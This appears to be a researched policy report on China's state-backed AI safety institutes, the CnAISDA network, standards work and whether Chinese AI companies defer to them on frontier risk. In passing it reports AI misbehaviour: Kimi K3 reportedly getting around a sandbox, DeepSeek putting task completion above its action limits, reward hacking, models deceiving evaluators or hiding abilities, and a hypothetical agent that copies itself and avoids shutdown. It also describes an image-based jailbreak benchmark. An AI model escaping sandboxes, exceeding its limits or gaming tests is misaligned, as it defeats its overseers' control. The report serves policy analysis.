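- start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent;
- specify a process by which it works out the right standards for itself.

They acknowledge that rules can't anticipate every situation and that acceptable motives might not persist after a large increase in intelligence. The same problems affect their proposal for rules on actions, since a capable system might find a harmful action that no rule mentions.

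A laboratory could have turned some of the paper's ideas into experiments. Peng Cheng's engineers, for example, could have built a small version of the monitor and tested how often an AI system got past it. The paper also criticizes Chinese academics and companies for paying more attention to developing AI than to AGI security, and calls for more training of specialists.

But the paper does not seem to have come out of Peng Cheng Laboratory. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* lists Peking University's computer science department as its affiliation, and a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it. Gao could warn of these risks with university colleagues and outside funding, without assigning any of his laboratory's staff to the problem.

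He continued to raise it, and by late 2023 he had published an article in a Party newspaper on how to keep people in control of AI. He also co-wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which received 153 citations in its first year. The survey distinguishes "forward" alignment, which means training a system to behave as intended, from "backward" alignment, which means gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. A Singaporean government agency cited the survey in detail in its guidance on generative AI. Gao's record on frontier risk is therefore much stronger than his laboratory's, so a leader's concern evidently does not always lead to a research programme.

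### What the sponsors want

Shenzhen funds Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang funds Zhejiang Lab, and a laboratory that a government funds to provide computing will presumably spend most of its money on that. But public funding alone can't explain low safety output. Shanghai AI Laboratory also depends on a city government, and its stated aims don't include safety either, yet it accounts for roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database.

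Sponsors' requests may not explain why Shanghai's laboratory does more safety research than the other two, because the city seems to have backed work that its laboratory's scientists had already begun. The city and the laboratory announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory in July 2024, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. In November 2023 the city's laboratory had already released MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether adding a related picture makes a model more likely to answer a dangerous request. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might comply if the user also sends a photograph of one. Officials may still have encouraged the scientists privately before the 2024 announcement.

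BAAI fits the sponsor explanation somewhat better. Beijing's plan for creating it mentioned ethics, and BAAI produced principles within six months. But most of its later tests dealt with harmful or politically unwelcome content, so its broad ethics mandate did not lead to much research on frontier risk.

A laboratory's everyday work may matter more than its formal mandate. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI both train general-purpose models and run public platforms for testing them. Adding safety tests to an existing platform takes fairly little work, and OpenCompass already included some when the Shanghai laboratory first put its code online in July 2023. An institute that mainly runs computers for other people has no such platform to extend. This explanation is inferred from four institutions, and Peng Cheng's part in training models in 2021 complicates it. Still, it fits the known facts better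 than a general explanation based on state funding.

### Leaders and teams

Peng Cheng Laboratory's director is concerned about safety, but the laboratory is not among China's leading safety laboratories, so a director's concern is not enough. BAAI is similar, since three people who had led it signed the Beijing red lines while it still did little technical work of its own on those dangers.

This explanation is more plausible when applied to the level below the director. Shanghai AI Laboratory has had a Large Model Safety Team under Shao Jing as well as a director who speaks about safety. A team leader can hire researchers, choose problems and defend a budget, which the head of a large computing centre is unlikely to have time to do. BAAI also fits, because its output is strongest in evaluation, where it has a team under Lin Yonghua. Peng Cheng's three papers are on unrelated subjects and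 look more like the work of individual researchers than of a programme.

Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's AI safety group, which may widen the gap. Concordia AI lists nobody from Peng Cheng Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab among the group's leaders. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year include the safety of agents and guardrails for AI systems.

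Leading a standards group probably strengthens an existing programme more than it creates one. A laboratory whose director leads such a group can learn early which tests regulators are likely to want and assign people to develop them. But BAAI had been testing models for years before the group met, and nobody from BAAI is among the group's leaders either.

### Foreign partners

Contact with foreign scientists does not seem to be the main cause of the differences in research output, though it could bring in ideas, co-authors and encouragement to study topics that are still unusual in China. If it were the main cause, BAAI should have the strongest technical record of the four, and it is not the leading producer of research. Its foreign contacts did make it an important convener. Its 2023 and 2024 conferences both included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers including Stuart Russell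 and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and it co-hosted the 2024 dialogue in Beijing.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's history fits even less well. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found few examples of the lab's international work, although the lab had already released several safety benchmarks. The research came first and probably led to the foreign interest.

A lack of foreign partners may partly explain why Peng Cheng Laboratory produces little frontier-safety research, since its military links make foreign institutes wary. But its researchers don't need a foreign partner to study open-weight models. Domestic partners might matter more. Concordia found in 2024 that the leading Chinese safety groups were mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, so a student or professor who wants to work on frontier risk has more potential collaborators there than in Shenzhen or Hangzhou,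 where the two labs are based.

### Secret research and uncounted research

Peng Cheng Laboratory may do relevant work that it doesn't publish. Its cyber range already has simulated networks and people who know how to attack them, so staff could directly test one frontier risk by giving an AI agent the range's exercises and measuring how far it got. The laboratory would have good reason to keep the results private, since they might help attackers or reveal what China's own cyber forces can do.

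There is no direct evidence that such tests exist. Secrecy is also too convenient an explanation, because it would fit even a complete lack of papers. The explanation would be more persuasive if the laboratory advertised jobs evaluating AI agents, or if its staff helped write standards for such tests. Even then, secrecy would explain only the missing work on cyberattacks and perhaps weapons. Research on whether a model deceives its developers is much less sensitive, and Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes it.

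The two laboratories may also have published work that goes uncounted, because Concordia's database leaves out most security research and safety papers about smaller models. These rules probably exclude more papers from a laboratory with Peng Cheng's expertise in cybersecurity than from one that trains and tests large language models. Some of the excluded work also bears on frontier risk. Security research, for instance, can help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, after which the developer could no longer restrict who uses it.

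This explanation is the easiest to check. A researcher could collect every AI paper from 2024 to 2026 that lists either laboratory, searching under both the Chinese and English names, and count the safety papers once under Concordia's rules and once with security and smaller models included. The researcher could then do the same for BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory for comparison. If Peng Cheng's total rose much more than the others' under the broader rules, the narrower definition would partly explain its low visibility. The researcher would still have to read the additional papers, because even a hundred studies of data privacy would count as work on *anquan* but not as evidence of work on frontier risk.

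## Do these institutes add up to a national AI safety institute?

China's state-backed institutes do not yet add up to a national AI safety institute (AISI). Together they can test advanced models, help write standards and hold talks with foreign scientists. But no public evidence shows that any of them can require a company to hand over its most capable model before release, and none has the legal power to stop a release. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which links several of them, mainly represents China abroad.

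A national body for frontier AI risk would need a mandate, so that companies and officials know whose findings count. It would need its own budget and permanent staff, because tests of AI models go out of date within months. It would also need access to models before release, especially downloadable ones, which nobody can recall afterward, and a way to warn officials who can act.

| Requirement | CnAISDA | Closest equivalent elsewhere in China |
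|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Speaks for China to foreign institutes | The CAC regulates public AI services; the committee TC260 writes standards |
| Money | No separate budget visible in mid-2025 | City funding for Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI |
| Staff | No dedicated staff visible in mid-2025 | Safety teams at Shanghai AI Laboratory; testers at CAICT |
| Access before release | None known | The CAC's review of public services, mainly for content |
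| Route to decision-makers | Well-connected individual experts | Zhou Bowen's post at TC260, which a deputy head of the CAC chairs |

Not all foreign institutes meet these requirements either. Elmgren and Guest point out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that the European Union's AI Office has regulatory powers but does almost no research. Canada, France and India each divided the work among several existing organisations, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The American scheme for giving the government early access to models is voluntary. So China could have a working equivalent without a single headquarters or a new law, provided that some organisation in the network does the work.

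### How CnAISDA came about

China was absent when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members were nine countries and the European Union. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings, but China had no official institute to represent it.

The idea of creating a national AI safety institute already had support in China. When Max Tegmark, a US-based AI safety advocate, raised the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", though it didn't specify which risks the system should cover.

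Elmgren and Guest saw two main obstacles to a national institute at the time. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local safety body and seemed to want national status for it. And if China built an institute like the British and American ones, the other countries might still refuse to let it into their network, which would be embarrassing. A network of existing institutions helped with the first problem because the government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai.

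CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding members:

- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
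- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab are not members. Peng Cheng's military links would be awkward in a body meant for talks with foreigners. Zhejiang Lab's absence may reflect its low profile in safety research.

CCID is the least expected member because it has had little to do with AI safety. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as CAICT does, and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development in a group otherwise dominated by people interested in safety.

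### Tsinghua's role and the launch document

CnAISDA is centered on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance hosted the Paris launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Two of the network's best-known experts, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, work at Tsinghua. So does Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who announced in Paris that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes. At its launch, the network listed ten experts but no director.

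Fu wrote that CnAISDA had "government support", but she did not say which ministry gave it. Singer and colleagues name the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, as one possibility. Knowing which ministry it was would help a foreign government judge how far to rely on CnAISDA's promises, since a ministry with power over AI companies could make them keep those promises.

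The organisers of the launch presented a document with six proposals. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. They also called for scientific agreement on red lines and the ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

In the English version of the document, the organisers called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but in the Chinese version they called only for early warning about such systems. A threshold is the stronger demand because people have to agree in advance on how much danger warrants a warning.

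The network's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The website was only in English when CnAISDA launched, and still seemed to be in June 2025, which suits a body that deals mainly with foreigners better than one that hopes to influence Chinese developers.

Elmgren and Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* and also worked on the Carnegie paper with Singer, so two of the main English accounts of this history share authors. DigiChina's article is therefore useful as a separate source for the list of members, Tsinghua's role and the lack of a named leader.

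### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 to be an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They planned to watch how seriously Chinese leaders treated frontier risk and whether concrete commitments followed. During the conference, companies renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA, which gave the network a domestic role but did not require it to test anything.

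*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that CnAISDA took part in technical workshops, policy discussions and international dialogues at the conference, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others. It describes no test result, standard or decision that came from CnAISDA itself. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible research team, and Singer and colleagues expected its members to gain more influence from the launch than the association itself.

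Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and had more than 100 full-time staff by mid-2025. China could easily afford this. The reported funding of Zhejiang Lab alone, if correct, is about six times that budget. China has public money for AI institutes but assigns too little of it, and too few people, to frontier risk.

China also has another new body for AI diplomacy besides CnAISDA. On 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization is based in Shanghai and focuses on training, infrastructure and other help for developing countries. No major Western democracy signed, so CnAISDA is probably still the more useful channel to the institutes in London and Washington.

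### The safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI, has the clearest record of activity among the city-level bodies. It opened in September 2024 under Zeng Yi and hosted a visit from the British institute the following month. Its researchers helped produce ForesightSafety Bench, and in early 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of the OpenClaw agent.

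Zeng also uses the post to bring others together. In March 2026 he chaired a meeting of the AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, and presented the programme's plan for the year. World Internet Conference (2026) lists Xue Lan and executives from the Chinese cybersecurity companies QiAnXin and 360 among the speakers.

The institute's own size is harder to establish. A slide at its opening listed Yang Yaodong, who already led a research group at Peking University, as one of the institute's "core research forces". If most of its scientists have similar arrangements, the institute may have done more to organise existing talent than to add new talent.

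The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment may also share staff with other institutes. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists the laboratory, Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation together as contributors, and gives five names for all three, starting with Zeng's. This is not suspicious, because many Chinese scientists hold several posts, but anyone who counts these as three separate safety teams may be counting some of the same people three times.

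Evidence is scarcest for the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, a joint body of the city and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The well-documented safety work in Shanghai is credited to the larger Shanghai AI Laboratory. The joint body may have its own staff, or it may be mainly a label for work that the larger laboratory would do anyway.

CnAISDA's founding list included neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai body. Both cities were still represented, Beijing by the Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, and Shanghai by Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA may have had to leave out the two bodies that had most openly sought national status to get the others to join.

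### Zhou Bowen and the standards committee

The standards committee TC260 is the most direct route for institute staff into official work. On 20 March 2026 it announced WG9, a working group on AI *anquan* chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI reported the appointment, and *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, independently confirms it. Concordia translates *anquan* in the group's name as "safety", while SESEC translates it as "security".

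TC260 is close to the regulator, as its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC. SESEC's *Agenda of SACTC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists both Wang and Zhou as speakers in the opening session on 31 March. CnAISDA's experts may know senior officials too, but Zhou now has a formal reason to meet the people who write China's AI rules, and a document to negotiate with them.

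The group began with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. At the first meeting, members discussed eight new proposals and five standards already under development. Zhou suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. More than 200 organisations attended the second full meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, and the agenda had grown to 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

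Two of the projects are for mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companions. The other sets basic requirements for AI agents, including human intervention in high-risk operations, records of what the agent did, and a way to shut it down in an emergency. The last two are directly relevant to loss of control, because to stop an agent, an operator must notice that something is wrong and have a switch that works.

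Zhou's chairmanship doesn't give his laboratory control of these rules. The CAC proposed the agent standard, and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile leads the drafting. Some members object that the technology is too immature for binding rules and that nobody has clearly defined an "agent". A chairman can steer such arguments and bring in evidence from his own researchers, but he still needs companies to agree and officials to approve.

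Like Zhou, Zhejiang Lab director Wang Jian has a role outside his institute. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed him to a 40-member scientific panel on AI. He serves in a personal capacity, so the post gives neither him nor his laboratory any authority over Chinese developers. It does give the director of a laboratory outside CnAISDA an international platform on AI risk.

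TC260 also addresses more distant dangers. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, warns in its preface that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human control. It also makes promoting innovation the "first priority". According to The Indian Express, the American research firm SemiAnalysis found that the framework lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators and hiding their abilities, but sets no mandatory duties for developers based on how capable their models are.

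### CAICT as the rival tester

If the government wanted an official tester, CAICT would be an obvious candidate because it already belongs to the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory would need new powers or a contract.

CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 in February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. The new version adds frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also covers agents and the use of AI in industries such as energy, finance and transport.

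CAICT plans to test for more risks than its published results cover. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 concerned agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia could not tell when it would test and report on all of them.

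CAICT also removes the models' names from its results. A regulator might see the full list, but a hospital choosing an agent can learn only that many agents fail. Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, publishes the names of the tested models in its reports.

Officials are increasingly interested in testing, but not always for frontier risks. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. It is unclear how this benchmark relates to CAICT's version 2.0. Both problems are worth fixing, but a model could pass tests for them and still help someone attack a power station.

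### Access before release

The CAC can make reviews compulsory, a power many foreign institutes lack, but it mainly checks services offered to the public for forbidden content. SemiAnalysis likewise found that binding Chinese rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has nearly the opposite problem. Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 conference, considers it perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it has statutory authority to demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Companies might also reasonably hesitate to share their secrets with the lab because it is a rival developer.

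Without early access, state institutes have no great advantage over other testers. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a downloadable model, in July 2026. The next month, researchers reported that it had got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the British institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Fangcun AI, a private Chinese company, has published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. The company reports large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over the limits on its actions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

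A Reuters report in The Standard adds that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside tests. That system could address frontier risk if the assessments covered dangerous capabilities and took place before release. The CAC could keep the legal power and ask CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to run the tests.

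### A division of labour or a diplomatic front?

Triolo thinks foreign observers were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He argues that China often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping organisations, and that a division of labour is emerging in AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models. Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks matter and how governments should handle them. CAICT and TC260 supply tests and standards, and CnAISDA gives foreigners a first point of contact.

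This describes the research quite well. It also explains why CnAISDA has no laboratory of its own, since several of its members do. But if the institutes worked as one system, they would use each other's results and duplicate less work. Instead, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and CAICT each have their own frontier-risk tests, and BAAI has started FlagSafe. Some duplication is useful because one team can catch another's mistakes, but there is little sign so far that the teams compare results or that anyone is responsible for settling disagreements between them.

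The less generous reading is that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front. It appeared just before an international summit, had an English website and no visible budget, and gave China a counterpart to institutes that had been meeting without it. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Graylin, writing alongside Triolo, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that company laboratories largely did not treat loss of control over AI as a priority, although some safety institutions were paying attention to it.

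"Front" is a fair description of CnAISDA's authority, but it is unfair to many of the people involved, since Yao, Xue and Zeng were warning about severe risks before the network existed. A channel for diplomacy is also useful in itself. Elmgren and Guest argued in 2024 that without a single Chinese counterpart, foreign institutes would have to guess which organisations mattered and might waste effort on ones without influence. CnAISDA reduces that problem, though a foreign official with an urgent question would still find eight institutions and no known director.

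Suppose Shanghai AI Laboratory discovers that a company's unreleased agent can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The laboratory could warn the company, Zhou could raise the matter with officials he knows through TC260, and CnAISDA could alert foreign institutes, but none of them could order the company to delay the release. A ministry or the CAC would have to do that, and no published procedure specifies whom the laboratory should call or how quickly an official must respond. The laboratory might also never discover the problem, because the company does not have to give it the agent.

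Triolo's account therefore describes who does what research better than the "front" reading, which is more accurate about who can act. Triolo concedes much of this. He thinks the remaining challenge is to combine the institutions' strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation.

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on AI that could make such a capability more necessary. Colville explains the proposal in detail in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban the export of systems with powerful cyberattack abilities, including high success rates at escaping sandboxes and replicating themselves. Companies would need a licence to export the technology behind a frontier model if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard.

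Officials can check a parameter count from a company's documents, but they need tests to find out whether a system can escape a sandbox or copy itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for self-replication since 2025, and CAICT now includes loss of control in its benchmark. If the ministries adopt the draft and choose either of them to test systems, a state institute would have a legal reason to examine a Chinese company's model for frontier risk before it goes abroad.

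## Do Chinese AI companies defer to the state institutes on frontier risk?

Chinese AI companies do not visibly defer to the state institutes on frontier risk. No public record shows Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance giving a state-backed institute an unreleased model to test for severe risks, or holding a model back because of an institute's findings. Zhipu comes closest. It helped Concordia AI write the companion to Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, and in August 2026 it took two extra weeks for safety evaluation before releasing its new flagship model for download.

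The companies pay close attention to regulators. A company that might seem to defer to an institute is usually either obeying a regulator or doing no frontier-risk work.

### How to recognise deference

A company defers to an institute if it leaves a judgement about frontier risk to the institute, or changes its conduct because of the institute's judgement. Other behaviour can look similar from outside, but it would leave different traces:

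| What the company does | What public records would show |
|---|---|
| Defers to an institute | A model report that gives the institute's verdict, or a delay that the company attributes to the institute's findings |
| Obeys a regulator | An entry in the CAC's register of approved AI services, or a change soon after a new rule |
| Uses an institute's benchmark | A score from a platform such as OpenCompass, with no sign that a bad score would have stopped the release |
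| Does no frontier-risk work | Model reports with capability scores only, and no published policy on severe risks |

A company that uses Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass to test its models still decides what score is good enough. It would be deferring to the laboratory if it also accepted the laboratory's threshold and kept any model that failed it off the market.

A company could take an institute's advice in private, and outsiders would see only a model released a few weeks late. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore private warnings. It is stronger evidence that they don't cite the institutes or produce joint test results with them, since companies would usually be glad to publicize both.

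The best-documented technical dependence is that of state institutes on companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory built SafeWork-R1 on an Alibaba model, and every model in its two rounds of risk tests came from a company. Many of those models were free to download, so the laboratory could test them without asking the companies. Its reports are evidence of its interest in the companies' models, but they don't show that the companies cooperated.

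### What the companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their own models. Of the six companies considered here, only Zhipu signed. By the summer of 2026 the Chinese signatories still had not published their frameworks, according to The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, calls this a real failure. Zhipu's work with Concordia doesn't fulfill this promise, because the companion framework is general guidance for developers of downloadable models, not a framework for Zhipu's own models.

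Frontier AI safety frameworks were becoming normal outside China. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 policies, none of them from a Chinese company. The list includes Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, so American and European companies are not the only ones that publish frameworks.

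The domestic commitments of December 2024 had more Chinese support. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and 16 other companies promised to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up safety teams. But CAICT's industry alliance collected the signatures, and cooperating with a body close to their regulator is a more obvious reason for companies to sign than respect for BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

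It is unclear whether DeepSeek still supports the commitments. AI Frontiers describes it as "conspicuously absent" from the second round, in July 2025. Concordia AI counted five new signatories on top of the original 17, a total that would include DeepSeek. They could both be right if DeepSeek did not sign the revised version but CAICT's website kept the original names. The first five commitments did not change, so DeepSeek's absence would not by itself mean it had withdrawn its earlier promises.

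The new signatories were two phone makers (Honor and Vivo), two cybersecurity companies (Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) and a telecoms equipment maker (ZTE), so their signatures add little to the control of frontier risk. CAICT also published summaries of 43 common practices for meeting the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and of little help in judging any single company. Concordia also reported that 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in early 2026.

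### How many developers publish safety results

Estimates of how often Chinese companies publish safety results differ partly because some count companies and others count models. The Cognitive Revolution puts the figure at five companies out of ten, while SemiAnalysis found results for only 3.6 per cent of models. These figures can both be correct, because a company that reported safety results for one model out of a hundred would count as a publisher in the first and barely affect the second.

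The count by model is more useful for judging frontier risk, because a safety report on last year's model gives little information about a new one that can use tools and work for hours. But 3.6 per cent probably exaggerates the neglect, since companies release many small or specialised models that may not need a full report. A better figure would cover only each company's most capable model at each release and separate tests for dangerous abilities from tests for insults and political content.

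The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, credits Zhipu and xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk. It also warns that such disclosures leave out important risks and that external reviews across the industry are "far from independent". The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave DeepSeek a failing grade.

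The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received failing grades, as bad as DeepSeek's, though neither has a Chinese state institute to defer to. Poor safety practice therefore doesn't need a specifically Chinese explanation, and a company's silence on frontier risk doesn't mean it has left the matter to BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Zhipu's two-week wait

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Zhipu said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because the model had advanced cybersecurity abilities.

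The concern was reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws for maintainers can also find them for attackers. Zhipu said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), an Italian technology report, cautions that these are the company's own results. Some of the flaws were in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

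Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The claim had some support, because when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the American models that Hugging Face tried refused to help investigate, and the company turned to the earlier GLM-5.2. Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

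The release fits the companion framework that Zhipu helped to write. Under that framework, if a downloadable model falls in the yellow zone, developers should release it in stages or only to approved users. Zhipu may have been following that advice, in which case Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework influenced the release of one of China's strongest models, at least indirectly.

There are reasons to doubt that Zhipu deferred to a state institute. In the statement that IT之家 quotes, Zhipu describes the evaluation as its own and mentions no institute. According to ilSoftware.it, it also promised at the launch to publish the weights, before it had finished the evaluation. If Zhipu had been leaving the decision to its testers, it would have made publication conditional on the results.

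Zhipu's two-week gap was also not unusual. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. A staged release also made commercial sense, because both companies could sell access to their models before competitors could host them. Zhipu could show that its evaluation mattered by publishing the tests, the results that would have stopped the release, and any changes it made to the model during those two weeks.

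The GLM-5.3 licence has a narrow safety clause. Companies with annual revenue above 10 billion US dollars must pass a security review before they can offer the model as a service to others. Zhipu carries out the review itself, although it could have named Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to do it. The rule could stop a careless large cloud company, but it doesn't apply to smaller services, and criminals running their own copies would ignore it.

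### Moonshot and the foreign testers

The state testers who examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights were British and American. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attempting other offensive operations. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

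Moonshot published the weights anyway. Like Zhipu, it set special terms for large companies that want to sell access to its model. They must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and some products must carry its branding. These terms seem designed to protect Moonshot's income, which makes it slightly more likely that Zhipu's revenue threshold also has a commercial purpose.

By late October Moonshot had partly changed course, and Concordia AI reported that "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The curbs are evidence that a Chinese company will limit a dangerous ability. Moonshot can apply them to the service it runs itself and to future models, but not to copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

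Moonshot had at least three possible reasons to act. The foreign assessment had publicly identified the weakness three months earlier. TC260's September framework had drawn official attention to more advanced risks. The draft ban of 16 October on exporting systems with powerful cyberattack abilities would matter a great deal to a company with customers abroad. Chinese AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue overseas, according to Graylin and colleagues. Any of the three reasons would explain the curbs without a warning from a Chinese institute, though the institutes may have influenced the officials who wrote the framework and the export proposal.

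### ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance's new AI data and safety department reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality, though its name and rank look promising. It is at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

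Data work can reduce frontier risk, for example by removing hazardous material before training, but it is a different job from testing trained models with the power to stop a release. ByteDance already had a team on Concordia's 2024 list of leading safety groups. The new department would be better evidence of frontier-risk work if it tested models for dangerous abilities and could veto their release, and better evidence of deference if it sent models to an outside institute.

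Concordia AI's October brief covered how DeepSeek reduces "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task it was given. This is relevant to loss of control, since a system that games its tests is hard to supervise. But customers also want an agent that does the work, so DeepSeek would have good reason to fix the problem even if it had no interest in frontier risk.

Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. That could give officials more influence over its decisions, but they could use it through the owners without involving a research institute. DeepSeek's poor grade suggests that any such influence had not yet led to much published safety work.

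CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. They called this "a new type of content security risk". Here an official tester worked with a company, but not the one that built the model. The test also took place after DeepSeek had released R1, and it concerned sensitive content more than dangerous abilities.

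In July 2025 CAICT published results from another exercise, which tested the security of models that write code, only one part of frontier risk. It covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It has invited companies to register for its 2026 tests. Registering would show that a company is willing to be tested, but it would show deference only if the company then acted on a bad result.

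Evidence on Tencent is the thinnest. It signed the December 2024 commitments and was among the companies whose models Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for its February 2026 report. But the commitments are general, and the laboratory chose which models to test. Neither shows that Tencent considers an institute's views when deciding whether to release a model.

### Do published warnings change models?

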